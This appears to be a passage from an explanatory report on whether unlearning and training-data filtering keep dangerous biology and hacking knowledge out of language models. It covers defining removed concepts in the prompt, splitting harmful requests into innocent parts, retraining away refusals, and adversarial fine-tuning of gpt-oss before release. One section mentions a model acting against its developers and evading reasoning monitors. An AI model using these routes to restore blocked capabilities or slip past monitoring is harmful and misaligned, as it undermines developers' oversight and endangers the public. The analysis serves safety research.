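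In the paper's example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer then removes the concept of a tiger completely, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user can therefore define a tiger from the remaining concepts, perhaps under another name, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing those concepts too would damage its knowledge of zebras.

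Shumailov and colleagues call pieces of knowledge axioms and the concepts built from them theorems. They conclude that developers who want to control what a model does must also filter its inputs and outputs. They expect this to be difficult because a question can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another, and an attacker can split a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts.

The argument is convincing for anything a user can define in a few sentences, and less convincing for a long list of experimental results. A definition is enough to explain what a tiger is, but the temperature at which a particular protein unfolds has to be measured. The user can put that number in the prompt only if they already have it or know where to look. Unlearning can therefore still be useful, because it makes the attacker find each missing piece.

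### Working out the missing facts

A more capable model might work out for itself what filtering removed. When O'Brien announced the filtering results in 2025, a commenter objected that a user could describe the effect they wanted without naming the forbidden thing, and the model could infer the rest from ordinary physics and chemistry. The same reasoning makes the model useful elsewhere, so if the commenter is right, only damage to its general skills would prevent this.

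*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains the AI company Thinking Machines' release policy, gives a reason to expect some gaps left by filtering training data to last. The company hypothesizes that much of the relevant biology consists of protocols, conditions and reagents that a model learns from particular documents and can't easily infer. But it accepts that a capable model may use general reasoning to reconstruct what a filter removed.

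How much this matters depends on how many facts are missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task needs ten facts the model never learned, and that it can work out each one with probability p. If the guesses are independent, it gets all ten right with probability

p¹⁰

If a model works out each of ten missing facts with probability p = 0.8, its chance of getting all ten right is about 11%. At p = 0.95 it is 60%, so a modest improvement in reasoning can undo most of the protection. Search can also raise the chance. If the user looks up five of the facts and the model works out the other five at p = 0.8, it rises from 11% to 33%. The true figures could be higher, because real facts are rarely independent and someone who can run experiments may discover which guess was wrong. This simple calculation also suggests that filtering could work well for several generations of models and then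 fail quite quickly.

### What a search tool adds

In a footnote to the original paper, O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that if a model can look up harmful information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model would probably add little. O'Brien (2026), one of the paper's two lead authors, has since retracted this argument in a forum post, saying it relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026, O'Brien, who already knew how to code, was getting "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that ran experiments around the clock.

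One researcher's experience with coding agents is limited evidence about biological weapons, but it shows where the footnote's argument is weak. Even if a search tool gives the person and the model the same documents, the model may be far better at using them, or may do more of the work.

Wallace and colleagues had measured the effect of browsing a year earlier, using gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to release. When they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, most of the improvement came from ending its refusals and letting it browse the web. In hacking exercises, browsing hardly helped. The trained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and it found something useful only 4% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had blocked every site they could find with solutions to the exercises. Still, it makes sense that search would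 help most when the model lacks information that has already been published.

### Skills made of shared pieces

Roger, who designed the retraining test with Deeb, has argued that removing knowledge could weaken skills as well as erase facts. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing a recursive function, which calls itself, requires patterns that Roger thought current models could not rediscover on their own. A developer who could remove such knowledge might keep several versions of a model, each knowing only what its work requires.

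Roger is mainly concerned about a model that acts against its developers, though also about one that a criminal misuses. Some knowledge that would help a model act against its developers is very hard to rediscover. The model might work out other knowledge with enough thought, but if it has to think in writing, a developer who monitors its reasoning might notice. Roger concedes that some abilities can't be removed this way, that their number will grow as models improve, and that the approach would not contain a radically superintelligent system.

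Coding is a hard test for this argument. Python's syntax is specific knowledge that a developer could in principle remove, but then the model couldn't write any Python, harmful or otherwise. A short manual in the prompt might also restore much of the skill if the model knew other programming languages. Even if every skill depends on knowledge that can be removed, removing it is useful only when the harmful use requires knowledge that ordinary work doesn't.

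AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, before the planned release of its weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept the model's general coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

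With the filter, the model scored 19 points below a perfect score instead of 9.5, but it kept most of the ability and still outperformed its predecessor. The filter may have missed a lot of relevant data, or general programming skill may account for most of the score. The unfiltered version was also close to the maximum, so a harder test might have shown a larger effect. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who filtered out hacking data and kept good coding scores still had a model that could hack.

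An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, gives some evidence that a model can be good at programming but much weaker at hacking. The Decoder reports that K3 did well on general tests but was far behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws. One possible explanation is that Moonshot trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so the answers would have taught K3 a lot about programming and little about attacks. However, the claim about K3's training comes from a US official's accusation, and models from different companies differ in many other ways.

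Wallace and colleagues' results suggest that hacking ability depends on general skill. They trained gpt-oss on 264 security puzzles, but its performance on professional-level ones improved only slightly, within the margin of error. Most of its failures had little to do with security: it managed its time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Fixing these general weaknesses would make a model better at hacking, even if information about hacking had been left out of its training data.

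### Who has the weights

Whether hiding knowledge is enough depends on what an attacker can do to the model. If the developer keeps the weights secure, outsiders can only send prompts. The developer can check the prompts and replies, fix any weaknesses it finds, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. A block that a few hundred steps of retraining would destroy may still hold up well, because the attacker can't retrain the model. RMU, for instance, resisted Jang and colleagues' reworded questions but not Deeb and Roger's retraining.

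Some risk remains because a developer can't assume that every method of hiding knowledge resists prompts. ELM failed on the same kind of questions. Someone could also steal the weights. O'Brien and colleagues expect filters on prompts to make attacks rarer without stopping all of them, so they see a use for data filtering in closed models too. They add that a company that removes dangerous knowledge from its model could keep the information in a separate database and give the model access only when it serves trusted users. The skill that made the filtered models unsafe in the open-book test would then be useful.

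Many companies let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. Thinking Machines, which runs such a service, says this allows more misuse than prompts alone but less than releasing the weights, because the provider can monitor customers and withdraw access. Hidden knowledge is a particular problem for these services because a customer could remove the block by accident while training the model on harmless documents. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo Circuit Breakers. The provider would therefore need to test the model both before and after fine-tuning.

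Releasing the weights removes nearly all of these controls. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, train away its refusals and connect it to whatever tools they like. The developer can't recall the copies, which stay available as search tools and agent software improve. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the best open models as only a few months behind the leading closed ones, so the concern applies to strong models too. O'Brien's change of mind took about a year, which would have been too late for a developer who had already released weights based on the 2025 footnote.

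O'Brien now worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open models, even though an attacker can retrain the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. A robust open model would have to be unable to learn the material or reason about it in context, and O'Brien thinks this will take new science beyond the existing techniques.

### Testing the worst case before release

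A developer can respond by attacking its own model first. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI considered an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further. Wallace and colleagues then took that attacker's role, training the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and, separately, to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

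This approach mostly avoids the question of whether knowledge is hidden or gone. If further training makes a model dangerous, the hazard is the same whether the training revealed the knowledge or taught it.

The released model scored about zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it always refused. After the training, it passed the approximate expert score of 20%, so its refusals had been almost no evidence of what it could do. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that purpose. It also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High, on all but one of the internal biology tests. The two were about equal on average on four outside tests from the nonprofit SecureBio.

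The hacking results were weaker. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Retrying helped with the professional puzzles, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching public code for flaws, but much less so to someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

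OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's safety advisory group concluded that even this fine-tuning did not bring the model to High in either area. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the fine-tuning method but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

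They did look at a milder change to the data. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores. The two also did about equally well on biology. This may look like evidence against filtering, but halving is very different from O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to remove nearly everything. If five documents contain a fact and a developer drops each with probability one half, all five disappear only about 3% of the time:

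(1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.03

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. On most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near its level. The researchers had not given those other models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated them and overestimated the risk gpt-oss added, which is the safer error. They also point out that if each new release is only two points better than the last, every release passes this comparison, yet after ten releases the best open model is 20 points better. They therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well.

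Thinking Machines followed a similar procedure in 2026 for its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or hacking tasks than existing open models did. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. The result is reassuring about refusals, but the procedure covers only the easier half of what OpenAI did, since Thinking Machines describes no training to make the models better at biology or hacking. The comparison with existing open models had also become less reassuring because, as Thinking Machines notes, Anthropic had by then reported that its Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of unknown flaws in major software and write working attacks without human guidance. Thinking Machines expects that its approach will have to change as its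 models get closer to that level.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that push the limit of hacking ability further. This aim is also relative to what already exists, so a model can meet it and still be better at hacking than all of its developer's earlier releases.

### The hazard in four cases

The table assumes that general skills are intact in every case.

| | Weights closed | Weights open |
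|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge hidden** | A prompt may get past the block, a customer's fine-tuning may undo it, or someone may steal the weights. Some blocks also stop the model from using dangerous text that a user supplies. | Anyone can bring the knowledge back with a little retraining, sometimes on harmless text. Nobody can monitor the use or recall the copies. |
| **Knowledge removed** | A user can supply the missing facts, or the model may look them up or work them out. The provider can watch for this and withdraw access. | The same routes are open without any monitoring. An attacker can also teach the model the missing material, but has to collect it first. |
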